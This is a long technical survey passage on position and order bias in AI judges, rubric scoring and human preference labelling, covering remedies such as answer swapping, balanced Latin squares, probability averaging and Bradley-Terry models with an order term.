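A judge that can declare a tie doesn't have to fall back on position when it is uncertain. In one test in *The Format is the Filter*, judges compared an answer with an identical copy. Qwen declared a tie in 99.6% of cases and DeepSeek in 95.8%, but Nemotron did so in only 42.3%, and its other verdicts strongly favoured the first copy. DeepSeek and Qwen still slightly favoured the second position when the answers differed, so their position bias isn't just a fallback for when they have no other basis for choosing.

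### Is this satisficing?

Satisficing theory also predicts larger order effects when a choice is harder, but uncertain AI judges may have little else in common with people who satisfice. People reading a list may tire or settle for an early option, whereas a transformer processes every token of both answers. A judge that writes out its reasoning could stop comparing too early, which would be closer to satisficing. But the theory predicts primacy for written lists, and the models that Labruna and colleagues tested showed both primacy and recency on written answers.

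Tjuatja, Chen and colleagues (2023) compared models with survey respondents more directly in *Do LLMs exhibit human-like response biases?* They gave nine models opinion questions from the Pew Research Center, including 271 with the options in the original and reversed orders. By their measure, three base Llama 2 models shifted in the direction typical of people, four models shifted significantly in the opposite direction, and two showed no significant change. All nine also changed their answers significantly in response to some typos or scrambled letters, although earlier research had found that these don't affect people's answers.

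Tjuatja and colleagues also checked whether less certain models are more easily influenced, as less certain people are. Across the biases they studied, they found no such link for seven of the nine models. For option order alone, the correlation between uncertainty and the size of the effect ranged from −0.85 for the smallest base Llama 2 model to +0.37 for a version of GPT-3.5.

The negative correlations may come partly from how the study measured uncertainty. It asked a model the same question 50 times and measured how much the answers varied. A model that always picks the first option gives the same answer every time, so it appears completely certain even though its answer depends only on the order. Labruna and colleagues avoided this problem by changing the evidence available to the model instead of inferring its uncertainty from its answers.

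## Removing the effect when verdicts are collected

Researchers can correct for position bias without knowing what causes it. PINE removes the order effect inside an open model, and developers can also train judges to depend less on order. The remedies below need only a judge's verdicts, or sometimes its probabilities, so they can work with closed models too. The most common one, averaging over both orders, gives neither position an advantage but makes the differences between models look smaller than they are.

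### Telling the judge to ignore order

The easiest remedy to try is telling the judge in the prompt not to let order influence it. Zheng and colleagues and Wang and colleagues both tested prompts with this instruction in 2023 and still found large order effects. Finding out whether the instruction helped a little or did harm would require comparing verdicts with and without it.

The Collective Intelligence Project (CIP) made such a comparison and found that the instruction can increase position bias. Across eight models, the judges picked "Response B" about 61% of the time. Neutral labels such as "ID_123" reduced this preference by 4 to 7 points but often did not eliminate it. CIP's essay gives no sample sizes for these tests, so the exact figures are uncertain, but the results are still a good reason to test any such instruction by swapping the answers before relying on it.

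### Random order

Tossing a coin to decide which answer comes first in each pair requires no extra verdicts, and it stops a model from gaining an advantage by systematically coming first more often than its rivals. In the earlier example of 100 pairs, model A won 70% when it came first and 50% when it came second, so its expected win rate under random order is 60%.

Chance can still put one model first more often than the other. Coin tosses put model A first in 60 or more of 100 pairs about 3% of the time, which would raise its expected win rate to at least 62%. A researcher can avoid this by randomly choosing exactly 50 pairs in which A goes first.

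Each verdict can still depend on the order of the answers. The judge in the example changes its verdict on 40 of the 100 pairs when the answers swap places, so the coin toss decides the winner of those 40. This matters little for a leaderboard that averages thousands of verdicts, but it matters more when each verdict becomes a training label.

### Both orders

Judging every pair in both orders puts each answer in each position once, but takes twice as many calls. If the goal is only to estimate a win rate, it may be better to use the extra calls on new pairs. In the example, 200 calls give a standard error of 3.7 points if they cover 100 pairs in both orders, and 3.5 points if they cover 200 pairs in one random order each. For that win rate, judging the second order is a better use of calls only when F is above 48% or when new questions and answers are hard to get. Judging both orders is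 mainly useful for finding which verdicts depend on order.

The researcher then has to decide what to do with pairs whose verdict changes when the answers are swapped. Zheng and colleagues recorded all of these as ties. *From Generation to Judgment* (2024), a survey of AI judging, notes that developers have widely adopted this swapping method for making preference data, and interprets such a tie as a sign that the judge can't confidently tell the answers apart. That is often right, but a judge with a strong position bias can also change its verdict on a pair where one answer is clearly better.

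Dropping pairs whose verdict flips when the order is swapped leaves only verdicts that are the same in both orders, which may suit training data if there are plenty of pairs. It is a poor way to measure how much better one model is than another, because the remaining pairs tend to be the easy ones, where the gap in quality was large enough to outweigh the effect of position. Different judges also drop different pairs, so their win rates are based on different sets of questions.

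Averaging the scores from both orders makes more use of the two calls. Balanced position calibration, which Wang and colleagues proposed in 2023, does this with scores from 1 to 10. Suppose A gets 9 and B gets 7 when A comes first, and A gets 7 and B gets 8 after the swap. The verdict flips, but A's average is 8 and B's is 7.5, so A wins.

Their full procedure also asks for an explanation before the scores and samples three sets of scores in each order. On 80 questions, it raised GPT-4's agreement with people from 52.7% to 62.5% and ChatGPT's from 44.4% to 58.7%. Taking all six samples in one random order reached 60.9% and 55.6%, so most of the gain came without the second order. Balancing the order added 1.6 points for GPT-4, or one question, and 3.1 points for ChatGPT, or two or three questions.

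The same six verdicts can help decide which pairs people should check. Wang and colleagues measured how mixed each pair's wins, ties and losses were and sent the most mixed 20% to human annotators. Agreement rose to 73.8% for GPT-4 and 71.3% for ChatGPT, close to the average annotator's 71.7%. However, the annotators' majority opinion was also the answer key, so the 16 human verdicts were probably correct by definition.

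Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, averaged over the two orders the probability of each possible verdict, which some models let users read, instead of averaging scores. Suppose a judge gives A a 90% chance of being better when A comes first and a 40% chance when it comes second. The tie rule would record a tie because the two verdicts disagree, but averaging gives A a 65% chance.

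With Llama-3.1-8B as the judge, picking a winner in each order and then combining the two verdicts gave 56.7% accuracy on RewardBench, counting each tie as half a point. Averaging the probabilities from the two orders before picking a winner gave 73.1%. The two procedures can differ only where the orders produce different verdicts, so the averaged probabilities must have favored the better answer in many of those cases.

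More consistent judges gain less from averaging. For GPT-4o, averaging probabilities raised accuracy from 89.7% to 90.5% when it gave only a verdict, and from 88.4% to 88.6% when it reasoned first. After reasoning, its probabilities were nearly always close to 0 or 1, which left little extra information to average.

Keeping the averaged probability instead of rounding it to a winner also helps. Rounding turns a 51% preference into a full win. For Llama-3.1-8B, keeping the probability reduced the mean squared error from 0.265 to 0.222, with almost the same accuracy.

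### Lists of three or more

For lists of answers, researchers can rotate the order, as in surveys, or use a balanced Latin square, which also makes each answer come right after every other answer equally often. With an odd number of answers, this balance usually takes two squares, so it needs twice as many orders as rotation. The table shows the number of calls per question for each method, and for separate pairwise judgments in both orders as a comparison.

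| Answers | All orders | Rotation | Balanced Latin square | Every pair, both orders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 6 | 3 | 6 | 6 |
| 4 | 24 | 4 | 4 | 12 |
| 5 | 120 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| 6 | 720 | 6 | 6 | 30 |
| 8 | 40,320 | 8 | 8 | 56 |

With four answers, the balanced square needs no more orders than rotation, so there is little reason to prefer rotation. Suppose answer A is so poor that whatever comes directly after it gains a point. In the rotation of ABCD, B comes directly after A in three of the four orders, so B's average score rises by 0.75 while C and D gain nothing. In the balanced square, B, C and D each gain 0.25, so the comparison among them is fair. A can't follow itself, so it gains nothing and ends up 0.25 points further behind the others than it should be.

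Xu and colleagues apply the same principle to the scores in a rubric, where a simple swap can't balance more than two options.

Many researchers shuffle the list of answers for each call. In *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF*, Sana, Wu and Wells (2026) had GPT-5.2 rank five models' answers to 3,000 questions. It ranked the answers to each question five times, in a new random order each time. Answers were ranked first between 17.9% and 22.4% of the time, depending on their position in the list, compared with the 20% expected without an order effect. Shuffling was probably enough to compare the five models, because there were many rankings and the effect was small. Shuffling is less reliable for any one question, because an answer has a 33% chance of never being listed first in five random orders. Rotating the answers would have listed each one first exactly once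 with the same number of calls.

The prompt with the smallest order effect isn't always the most accurate. In 2025, Wang and colleagues compared two ways for GPT-4o to rank a list. Comparing every pair within the prompt produced less position bias than asking for the ranking directly. But the direct ranking was correct on 86.8% of MT-Bench pairs, compared with 80.8% for the pairwise comparisons.

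### Estimating the order effect and subtracting it

Random and balanced orders spread the order effect evenly. A regression can instead estimate the effect and remove it. It works with log-odds, the natural logarithm of p / (1 − p), where p is a probability. A probability of 50% has log-odds of 0, 73% has about 1, and 88% has about 2. The model is

log-odds that the first answer wins = s_first − s_second + b,

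where s_first and s_second are the quality scores of the two models and b is the order term. A positive b favours the first place and a negative b the second. Without b, this is the Bradley-Terry model.

Davidson and Beaver published this extension in 1977. In sports, the same term represents home advantage. Free software can fit the extended model, including the package described in *Bradley-Terry Models in R* (2025). *Accounting for Bias Enables Sustainable LLM Evaluation* (2026) recommends that any system based on pairwise judgments use a model of this kind instead of average win rates.

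The regression needs only one call per pair, but the researcher has to record which answer came first. Many preference datasets keep only the chosen and the rejected answer, so the correction cannot be made later.

Estimating b is simpler when the judge reports probabilities. *Efficient LLM Comparative Assessment* (2024) derives it from the average probability the judge gives to the first position. If that average is 73%, b is about 1. *Generalised Probabilistic Modelling and Improved Uncertainty Estimation in Comparative LLM-as-a-judge* (2025) instead estimates a home-advantage term by maximum likelihood, choosing the value that best fits all the judge's probabilities.

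Cai, Fan and colleagues (2026) prove in *DIAL* that quality can often be separated from position even when the judge sees each pair in only one order. Suppose a judge always sees model A before B, B before C, and A before C, and the first answer wins 73% of the time in each comparison, a log-odds of about 1. Without an order effect, the log-odds of A beating C should equal the log-odds of A beating B plus those of B beating C. That sum is 2, so A should beat C 88% of the time. A wins only 73% of the time because the order term, b, enters once in the comparison of A and C but twice in the sum. Here b is 1 and the three models are equally good.

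Any loop of three models works this way, but some designs don't. If the older model in each pair always comes first, a judge that favours the first position produces the same results as one that prefers older models, and collecting more data with that design can't distinguish the two.

The method also assumes that each model's score is the same in all its comparisons. *BayesJudge* avoids this assumption by giving each pair its own quality difference, but it then needs verdicts on each pair in both orders. If d is the difference in quality and b is the effect of coming first, the log-odds in A's favour are d + b when A comes first and d − b when it comes second, so half their sum is d and half their difference is b.

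### Why averaging shrinks differences

Suppose A is better than B by a log-odds of 0.4, so a judge without an order effect would choose A 60% of the time. Suppose the actual judge has an order term of 1.

- When A comes first, its log-odds are 0.4 + 1 = 1.4, and it wins 80% of the time.
- When A comes second, its log-odds are 0.4 − 1 = −0.6, and it wins 35% of the time.
- The average of the two unrounded win rates is 58%.
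- The average of the two log-odds is 0.4, which converts back to the correct 60%.

The two averages differ because probabilities can't go above 100%. Coming first raises A's chance by 20 points, while coming second lowers it by 25.

The rules for flipped pairs give different results for this judge. Counting each flip as half a win gives A 58%, the same as random order, which understates A's lead. Dropping the flips gives 69%, which overstates it, because winning in both orders is a harder test that favours the stronger answer more. The log-odds among the remaining pairs are 0.8, exactly twice the true difference.

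The error from averaging grows with the order term. In this table, A's true advantage is always 0.4.

| Order term b | A wins when first | A wins when second | Average | Share of the log-odds that remains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 60% | 60% | 100% |
| 1 | 80% | 35% | 58% | 79% |
| 2 | 92% | 17% | 54% | 43% |
| 3 | 97% | 7% | 52% | 18% |

*OSCAR* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives a general rule for two answers that are almost equally good. Averaging over both orders multiplies the log-odds by about 1 − D², where D is the judge's directional effect on equally good answers. If a judge picks the first of two equal answers 90% of the time, D is 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8, so averaging leaves about 36% of the log-odds.

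Real judges have order terms across this whole range. *BayesJudge* estimated them for three judges on news summaries. Here b is twice its model's bias parameter. The last two columns follow from b and apply to equal or nearly equal summaries.

| Judge | Published estimate | Order term b | Chance that the first answer wins | Share of the log-odds left by averaging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | −0.11 | −0.22 | 45% | 99% |
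| GPT-4o-mini | −0.57 | −1.14 | 24% | 73% |
| Claude-Haiku-4.5 | −2.35 | −4.70 | 1% | 4% |

Averaging over both orders is fine for DeepSeek, but for Claude it would hide almost any difference between two similar summaries. Claude would choose the first summary half the time only if it were so much better that an unbiased judge would choose it 99% of the time.

These estimates may be too small. In a simulation, *BayesJudge* estimated a bias of 1.40 for a judge whose true bias was 2.0. One likely reason is the method's starting assumption that biases are probably close to zero, which pulls large estimates down.

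### When the shrinkage matters

If the judge has one fixed order term, averaging over balanced orders makes the better model's lead look smaller but leaves it ahead. A developer who only wants to know which of two models is better can therefore average safely, given enough data.

Averaging causes more trouble in a ranking of many models. Suppose a judge has an order term of 2, A is better than B by 1, and B is better than C by 1. Averaged over both orders, A beats B 61% of the time and B beats C 61% of the time. From these rates, the Bradley-Terry model predicts that A beats C 71% of the time, but the true average is 74%. Cai and colleagues point out that averaged results generally don't fit any single set of Bradley-Terry scores, even if the judge's underlying preferences do. Averaging first is still common. For example, *Who can we trust?* (2026) combines several judges and averages their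 probabilities over both orders before fitting the model.

Some methods for combining judges estimate each judge's sensitivity, meaning how strongly a difference in quality affects its verdicts, and give less weight to judges with low sensitivity. Position bias can make a judge look less sensitive than it is. Liu and colleagues tested this by estimating order terms on 594 prompts and sensitivities on another 198. Including the order term raised the estimated sensitivity of 14 of the 15 judges they could compare. For Llama-4-Scout, it rose from 0.36 to 0.67. Without the term, the estimates were close to what the 1 − D² rule predicted.

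Including the order term can change which model ranks first. On MT-Bench, the combined judges ranked Claude-v1 first without the term and GPT-4 first with it, and the ranking with the term matched the one from human votes. On three of four datasets, the term also changed which three judges appeared least sensitive. It improved predictions of new verdicts on all four, reducing log loss, a standard measure of prediction error, by 14% to 23%. This improvement is weaker evidence of a better ranking, because knowing which position a judge favours helps predict its verdicts even if the quality scores stay the same.

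### What a regression can't recover

The regression corrects the models' scores, but it can't determine which answer should have won a particular flipped pair. It also can't restore information missing from the verdicts. If a judge picks the second answer 99% of the time, nearly all its verdicts are the same regardless of the answers' content. The factor 1 − D² also measures how much information each verdict provides about a small difference in quality. For Claude-Haiku-4.5 it is about 0.036, so measuring that difference equally well would take about 28 times as many verdicts as with an unbiased judge.

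Another judge in Liu and colleagues' study, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B, was even more extreme, choosing the first answer in more than 99% of its verdicts on swapped pairs. In the test on separate prompts, its estimated sensitivity was zero even with the order term. It may have some ability to tell good answers from bad ones, but that ability can't be detected from these verdicts, and replacing the judge would be more practical than correcting it.

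A single order term also assumes that the judge favours the same position by the same amount on every task. Shi and colleagues' results for Claude 3.5 Sonnet show that this can be false. If a judge has an order term of 1 on half its tasks and −1 on the other half, the regression may estimate a term near zero and correct almost nothing, although order strongly affects the verdicts on both halves. Estimating a separate term for each task solves this if each task has enough comparisons and the researcher knows which tasks to separate.

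## The order of scores and criteria in a rubric

Pointwise judges score one answer at a time, so they avoid the effects of candidate order, but scoring from a rubric is still a multiple-choice question. A typical prompt names a quality, such as coherence, and describes what an answer needs to earn each score from 1 to 5. The judge picks the description that fits best. A judge that favours the last option will give too many 5s when the rubric runs from 1 to 5 and too many 1s when it runs from 5 to 1.

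This bias is hard to notice in ordinary use. If the rubric always lists 5 last and the judge gives many 5s, the answers may be good or the judge may favour whichever score is listed last. It is impossible to tell which from the scores alone.

### Balanced permutation

Xu and colleagues separated the two explanations by moving the scores around. Their judges scored each answer ten times, with the descriptions in a different order each time. Five of the orders rotate the usual sequence, as in the rotation of candidates, and five rotate its reverse:

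12345, 23451, 34512, 45123, 51234

54321, 43215, 32154, 21543, 15432

Across the ten orders, each score appears in each place exactly twice. A judge that gives an answer a 4 in every order therefore picks each place twice, whether or not the answer deserves it. The totals for the places can be uneven only if the judge prefers some places to others.

Without such a preference, each place should get 20% of the picks. The chi-squared test measures how far the picks depart from that. For each place, it squares the difference between the actual and expected number of picks and divides by the expected number, then adds up the five results. With five places, chance alone gives a total above 9.49 only 5% of the time.

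For example, Gemma-3-27B scored 400 news summaries on four criteria in ten orders. That makes 16,000 picks, or an expected 3,200 for each of the five places. It picked the first place about 1,840 times and the last about 5,020 times. Those two places contribute roughly 580 and 1,040 to the chi-square statistic of 1,692. These values are approximate because the test treats the ten picks for the same summary and criterion as independent, which they aren't, but the lean toward the last place is too large to be in doubt.

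Xu and colleagues tested six open models as judges on four datasets. Two of the datasets, the news summaries and a set of short stories, had human ratings. Every judge had a significant position bias on both of these, except GPT-OSS-120B on the stories. The table shows the results for the summaries.

| Judge | Picks in first place | Picks in last place | Kendall's tau | Top summary changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
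| GPT-OSS-20B | 27.8% | 16.8% | 0.67 | 41.0% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 20.3% | 21.1% | 0.72 | 38.2% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 20.9% | 23.7% | 0.73 | 38.0% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 18.4% | 22.9% | 0.85 | 26.0% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 21.6% | 24.3% | 0.78 | 36.0% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 11.5% | 31.4% | 0.81 | 33.2% |

The direction of the order effect depends on the judge, as it does with pairs of answers. Given the same prompts, GPT-OSS-20B favoured the first position and Gemma-3-27B favoured the last.

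Telling the judges to ignore the order left the bias almost unchanged, and writing the rubric as prose instead of a list made it 21% stronger. Adding two worked examples, one for each end of the scale, reduced the bias by about a third. For five of the six judges, the bias was weakest with three or five score levels and stronger with two or nine.

Balanced permutation can't detect a preference for a particular number, because a judge that gives too many 4s in every order still spreads its picks evenly across positions. *Rubric Semantics or Numerical Priors?* (2026) tests for this preference by reversing which end of the scale means "good" and converting the scores to a common scale. It then compares the disagreement between the original and reversed scores with the disagreement between repeated runs without the reversal.

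### Little average bias, different rankings

The last two columns of the table compare two rankings of the four summaries of each article, one from the usual fixed order and one from the average of the ten balanced orders. Kendall's tau is 1 when two rankings agree completely and −1 when one is the reverse of the other. Four summaries form six pairs, so a tau of 0.67 means about one pair in six has swapped. Across the three datasets with several answers to rank, tau was between 0.65 and 0.85, and the top answer changed on 15% to 41% of prompts.

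GPT-OSS-120B picked the first and last places almost equally often, but its top summary changed more often than that of Gemma-3-27B, the most biased judge. Xu and colleagues explain that a ranking depends on how much individual scores vary as well as on the average bias. If reversing the rubric raises one summary from 3 to 4 and lowers another from 4 to 3, the two summaries swap ranks, but the changes cancel out in the totals because one favours an earlier place in the rubric and the other a later one.

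Ties may account for some of the changes. A single order gives whole-number scores, so two summaries can share first place with a 4. Averaging over ten orders might give them 4.1 and 4.3, which breaks the tie. Comparing two fixed orders would show the influence of order more directly. Chance probably matters less, because the judges ran at temperature 0 and their scores hardly varied between repeats.

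The same distinction applies to corrections, some of which reduce a model's preference for certain letters but not how often its answers flip. *One Bias Score, Two Factors* tested 41 open models on 12 multiple-choice benchmarks. Dividing out a model's general preference for each letter made its flips less one-sided but removed almost none of them. Combining each order with its reverse removed about a third of the flips, although the resulting stable answer was wrong for some of those questions. In *A, B, C, or Stable?* (2026), letting a Llama model reason made its accuracy depend much less on which letter marked the correct answer, but its flip rate stayed the same.

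### How high scores hide the effect

A test can also miss position bias if its questions are too easy. Tamba (2026) introduced inspect_permute, a tool that repeats a multiple-choice question with its options in every possible order (24 orders for four options), in *Position Bias is Hidden Behind Ceiling Effects*. Tamba used it to test GPT-4o-mini, Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok 3 on questions from five subjects in MMLU, a widely used knowledge test. The bias was statistically detectable only where a model's accuracy was between roughly 60% and 95%.

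The upper limit arises because a model that knows the answer picks it in every order, so its picks spread evenly over the four places. Suppose a model is right 98% of the time and picks A whenever it doesn't know the answer. Its errors depend entirely on position, yet A gets only 27% of the picks instead of 25%. Tamba's 24,000 calls allow for 50 questions per model and subject, or 1,200 picks, which would give a chi-squared statistic of about 2.6, far below the 7.8 needed for significance. If the same model were right only 80% of the time, A would get 45% of the picks and the bias would be obvious.

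Leading models now score too high on MMLU for it to reveal order bias, and Tamba advises reading a missing signal there as "not measurable, not unbiased". Rubric scoring usually has no answer key, but it likely has a similar problem. If most answers in a test set clearly deserve a 1 or a 5, a judge may seem unaffected by order even if order changes its scores for the answers in between.

### The order of criteria

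Some prompts ask for several scores at once. Xu and colleagues had their judges rate stories on six criteria, including coherence, surprise and engagement, and summaries on four, with one score per line. This time the researchers kept the scale fixed and balanced the order of the criteria, using 12 orders for the stories and 8 for the summaries.

They used a Friedman test, which ranks the scores a text receives for a criterion in each position and checks whether some positions consistently rank higher. Position had a significant effect in 58 of 60 combinations of judge and criterion. The gap between a criterion's best and worst positions, averaged over the criteria, ranged from 0.21 to 0.53 points on the five-point scale, depending on the judge and dataset. The largest gap for any one criterion was 0.80. Qwen3.5-9B scored engagement 0.52 points above its usual level when that criterion came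 first and 0.25 below when it came fourth. Balancing the score levels would not remove this effect.

One possible cause is that the judge's earlier scores are already in the text when it writes the next one. *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (2026) gave judges a random score, presented as a genuine earlier score for the work they were grading, and concluded that such scores make the new score less independent. The prompts with an earlier score also included an attempt number, which may explain part of the effect. An earlier score on the same criterion is also a stronger hint than a score on a different one.

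The simplest remedy is to ask about each criterion in a separate call, so the criteria have no order. *Autorubric* (2026), a framework for rubric-based judging, does this. The main tests in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) do too, partly to avoid halo effects, in which a rater's impression of one quality influences their ratings of the others. Six criteria then need six calls, although *Autorubric* reduces the cost by caching the text the calls share.

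If the criteria have to stay in one prompt, averaging scores over several orders can help. For GPT-OSS-20B on the stories, this raised the average correlation with human ratings to 0.29, from 0.20 with the same number of calls in one fixed order. The improvement was statistically significant in 6 of the 12 combinations of judge and dataset. Random orders did about as well as balanced ones.

### Shuffling a scale or reversing it

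Shuffling a rubric's criteria does no obvious harm, because they have no natural order. Survey researchers treat ordered lists, such as scores, differently. Pew Research Center's *Writing Survey Questions* explains that Pew randomises many unordered lists but generally keeps scales in sequence, because the sequence helps people place their answer. Pew can reverse a scale for some respondents instead of shuffling it. In one question about abortion, half the sample sees the options from "legal in all cases" to "illegal in all cases", and the other half sees them in reverse.

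Reversing a scale spreads the order effect between its two ends but doesn't remove it. In *The Impact of Question and Scale Characteristics on Scale Direction Effects*, Yan, Keusch and He (2018) analysed 628 questions from American election surveys that randomly assigned the scale's direction. On average, 46.0% of people chose an answer from a given half of the scale when that half came first, and 43.5% did when it came last. About a quarter of the questions showed a significant primacy effect, and scales with five or six points were more prone to it than shorter ones.

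A small language model was apparently far more sensitive. In *Beyond Marginal Distributions* (2026), versions of Phi-3-mini answered survey questions, and reversing the scale moved the average answer by about 0.20 on a 0-to-1 scale. The researchers then followed survey practice and kept the reversed scale for half of the responses.

People work harder to answer a question when its response options are out of order. In *Re-Examining the Middle Means Typical and the Left and Top Means First*, Höhne, Lenzner and colleagues (2021) tracked people's eyes as they answered two agree-disagree questions. When the options were in the order "it depends", "agree strongly", "disagree strongly", "agree", "disagree", people's eyes made about seven more stops on them than when the scale was in sequence. Höhne and colleagues recommend a logical order, though the study measured effort and not the quality of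 the answers.

*Evaluating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Li, Dou and colleagues, 2025) is the closest test for AI judges. It compared rubrics running from 1 to 5, from 5 to 1, and in random order. Replacing the usual 1-to-5 order with one of the others changed between 19% and 46% of the scores, mostly by one point. The study didn't measure how often scores change when the same prompt is simply repeated, so some of these changes may be due to chance. The table shows the rank correlation with human scores, averaged here over the two datasets that included human scores.

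| Judge | 1 to 5 | 5 to 1 | Random order |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.560 | 0.580 | 0.577 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.527 | 0.530 | 0.510 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.537 | 0.546 | 0.532 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.506 | 0.505 | 0.480 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 0.501 | 0.515 | 0.490 |

Reversing the scale did no harm on average and may have helped slightly. Scrambling it lowered the correlation for four of the five judges, all but GPT-4o. Li and colleagues advise against random orders. That seems reasonable for a single call, but the differences are small.

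Eight of the ten balanced orders break the scale by putting 5 next to 1. Even so, Xu and colleagues found that average scores from all ten orders agreed with human ratings significantly better than averages from ten calls in the usual order in 8 of 12 cases, and never significantly worse. The gains were clearest for strongly biased judges. Ten random orders did about as well as the balanced ones. Three balanced orders achieved 70% of the gain over a single call and five achieved 87%, while repeating the usual order ten times achieved 8%. Any difficulty created by scrambling the scale therefore seems smaller than the benefit of averaging over orders, at least for strongly biased judges.

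Averaging only the upward and downward orders might achieve much of this with two calls and no scrambling. Suppose an answer deserves a 4, but the judge picks whichever score comes last 20% of the time. The answer averages 4.2 when the rubric runs upward and 3.4 when it runs downward, for a combined average of 3.8. All ten balanced orders would also give 3.8, because the scores in each place average 3 under either design. An answer that deserves a 2 would get 2.2, so the gap between the two answers shrinks from 2 points to 1.6, but the better answer still scores higher. Real judges may not behave this simply, and neither team reports results for this pair of orders. The pair also can't distinguish a preference for the score 3 from a preference for the middle place, since 3 is in the middle both times.

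## Order effects in labels given by people

Many reward models learn from the preferences of people, who also saw the answers in some order. An annotator may judge dozens of items in one sitting, so earlier items can affect how they judge later ones. On average, order seems to shift human labels by a few percentage points. How often it changes an individual label is much less certain, because labelling projects rarely show people the same pair twice.

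### Labelling as a kind of survey

Eckman, Plank and Kreuter (2024), in *Position*, argue that labelling training data is much like answering a survey. An annotator reads a prompt and picks from a fixed set of answers. The question may be factual (is there a bicycle in this photo?) or a matter of opinion (which reply is more helpful?). Either way, the annotator has to understand the question, form a judgment and match it to an option. Annotators can also take the same shortcuts as survey respondents.

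They also describe several differences between surveys and labelling tasks. A survey asks many different questions, mostly about the respondent, and ends when the questions run out. A labelling task asks nearly the same question about one outside object after another, and annotators often continue until they choose to stop. Annotators therefore have more chance to get bored, gain practice and compare each item with earlier ones. Preference labelling falls between the two, because the annotator judges someone else's text but often has to rely on personal opinion.

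A survey estimates what share of a population holds a view, while labels are used to train a model to predict labels for new items. Eckman and colleagues recommend giving annotators the items in random order, but note that this doesn't eliminate order effects. The random errors that remain often matter little for a survey total, but they add noise to training data, so a model needs more examples to learn the underlying pattern.

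Random order is also incompatible with active learning, in which an algorithm picks the next item to label based on which would help the model most. Eckman and colleagues suggest that if context effects are large, the algorithm should also account for how each item might affect the annotator's view of the next.

### Two answers side by side

Nvidia's preference data shows a small lean toward the second answer, but the cause is unclear. In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024) had three to five annotators compare each pair of model answers. The annotators first rated each answer separately on qualities such as helpfulness, then said which was better and by how much. They could not call two good answers a tie. The researchers averaged the three most similar preference scores for each pair and rounded the result.

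The second answer won 41.6% of the pairs and the first won 36.5%, while the rest averaged out to no preference. If the order had been random, D would be −5.1 points. Most of the gap came from slight preferences, which favored the second answer in 18.5% of pairs and the first in 14.8%.

The researchers offer two explanations. Stronger models may have written more of the second answers, or annotators may have favoured whatever they read last. The separate helpfulness ratings show a similar gap, with the second answer rated higher in 39.3% of pairs and the first in 33.9%, but they don't show which explanation is right because annotators saw both answers when giving them. Showing each pair in the opposite order to half of its annotators would have distinguished the two explanations.

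In *PARIKSHA*, Watts, Gumma and colleagues (2024) compared 30 models in ten Indian languages. Workers judged pairs of answers on smartphones and explained their choices aloud. The researchers repeated 10% of the pairs, almost 2,000 in all, with the answers in the opposite order. On average, the workers and GPT-4 each gave the same verdict more than 90% of the time.

However, each human verdict was the majority vote of three people, and majority votes vary less than individual ones. If three annotators each pick answer A 80% of the time, whatever the order, two individual verdicts would disagree 32% of the time, but two majority verdicts would disagree only about 19% of the time. GPT-4's verdicts did not have this advantage. Many of the pairs were probably also easy to judge, because the models ranged from GPT-4o to small ones that did badly in every language.

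People also change their minds when the order of the answers stays the same. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people judged 75 pairs of answers again after three days and preferred the same answer in 68.0% of them. The figure was 73.9% where they had first called one answer much better and 58.6% where they had called it slightly better, but there were only 29 pairs in the latter group, too few to distinguish the result from 50%. A flip rate of 30% after a swap in a similar group of people could therefore be mostly chance, so studies of order effects in people need repeats in the same order as much as studies of AI judges do.

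Some statistical methods assume that people have no position bias. Cai and colleagues' method estimates an order term for each AI judge but none for the pooled human votes, which serve as the standard for correcting the AI scores. This omission does little harm if each model's answers come first and second equally often. But if people choose the second answer 5.1 percentage points more often than the first, a model whose answers always come second gets a false lead of about 18 Elo points over an equally good rival.

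### Fifty tweets in a row

The order in which annotators see items during a session can affect their labels, even when each item appears alone. In *Order Effects in Annotation Tasks* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2024), 908 annotators each labelled up to 50 tweets for hate speech and for offensive language. Together they produced 44,550 annotations of 3,000 tweets.

Annotators became less likely to label tweets hateful or offensive as they went on. They were about 2.8 percentage points less likely to call the fiftieth tweet hateful than the first, and 4.5 points less likely to call it offensive. The researchers had put the tweets in random order, so the later ones should have been no milder on average. Adjusting for differences between annotators or between batches hardly changed the result.

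Two explanations fit this pattern. Annotators may have grown tired or bored and stopped looking for problems. Or the hateful tweets they had already read may have made later ones seem mild, which would be a contrast effect.

The design can't separate these explanations because everyone who labelled a batch saw its tweets in the same order. For example, all 15 people who labelled the fortieth tweet in a batch reached it after the same 39 tweets. To test for fatigue, some people would have to see that tweet early and others late, and to test for context, some would have to see it after mild tweets and others after hateful ones. Shuffling the batch separately for each annotator would have created both kinds of variation.

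The fixed sequence also makes the estimates less certain than they look. The published standard errors are about what 44,550 independent labels would give, but people who label the same tweet tend to agree. If their labels had a correlation of 0.2, the standard errors would nearly double. The drop for offensive language would still be statistically significant, but the drop for hate speech would be borderline.

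### Two questions about one tweet

The annotations came from an experiment on the labelling form, described in *Annotation Sensitivity* (Kern, Eckman and colleagues, 2023). The researchers randomly assigned each annotator to one of five versions of the form, and all five groups labelled the same 3,000 tweets. They then trained BERT, a language model often used for classification, separately on each version's labels. The table shows the share of labels of each kind and the trained models' balanced accuracy, the average of their accuracy on tweets with the label and on tweets without it. The researchers tested all the models on the same test set, which combined labels from all five versions.

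| Version of the form | Offensive | Hateful | Accuracy, offensive | Accuracy, hateful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both labels on one screen | 51.6% | 26.8% | 77.2% | 69.0% |
| Two screens per tweet, hate speech first | 58.8% | 29.6% | 79.2% | 70.4% |
| Two screens per tweet, offensive language first | 58.5% | 28.2% | 80.2% | 68.1% |
| Hate speech for all tweets, then offensive language | 54.4% | 33.5% | 79.7% | 70.1% |
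| Offensive language for all tweets, then hate speech | 59.0% | 31.8% | 79.4% | 69.6% |

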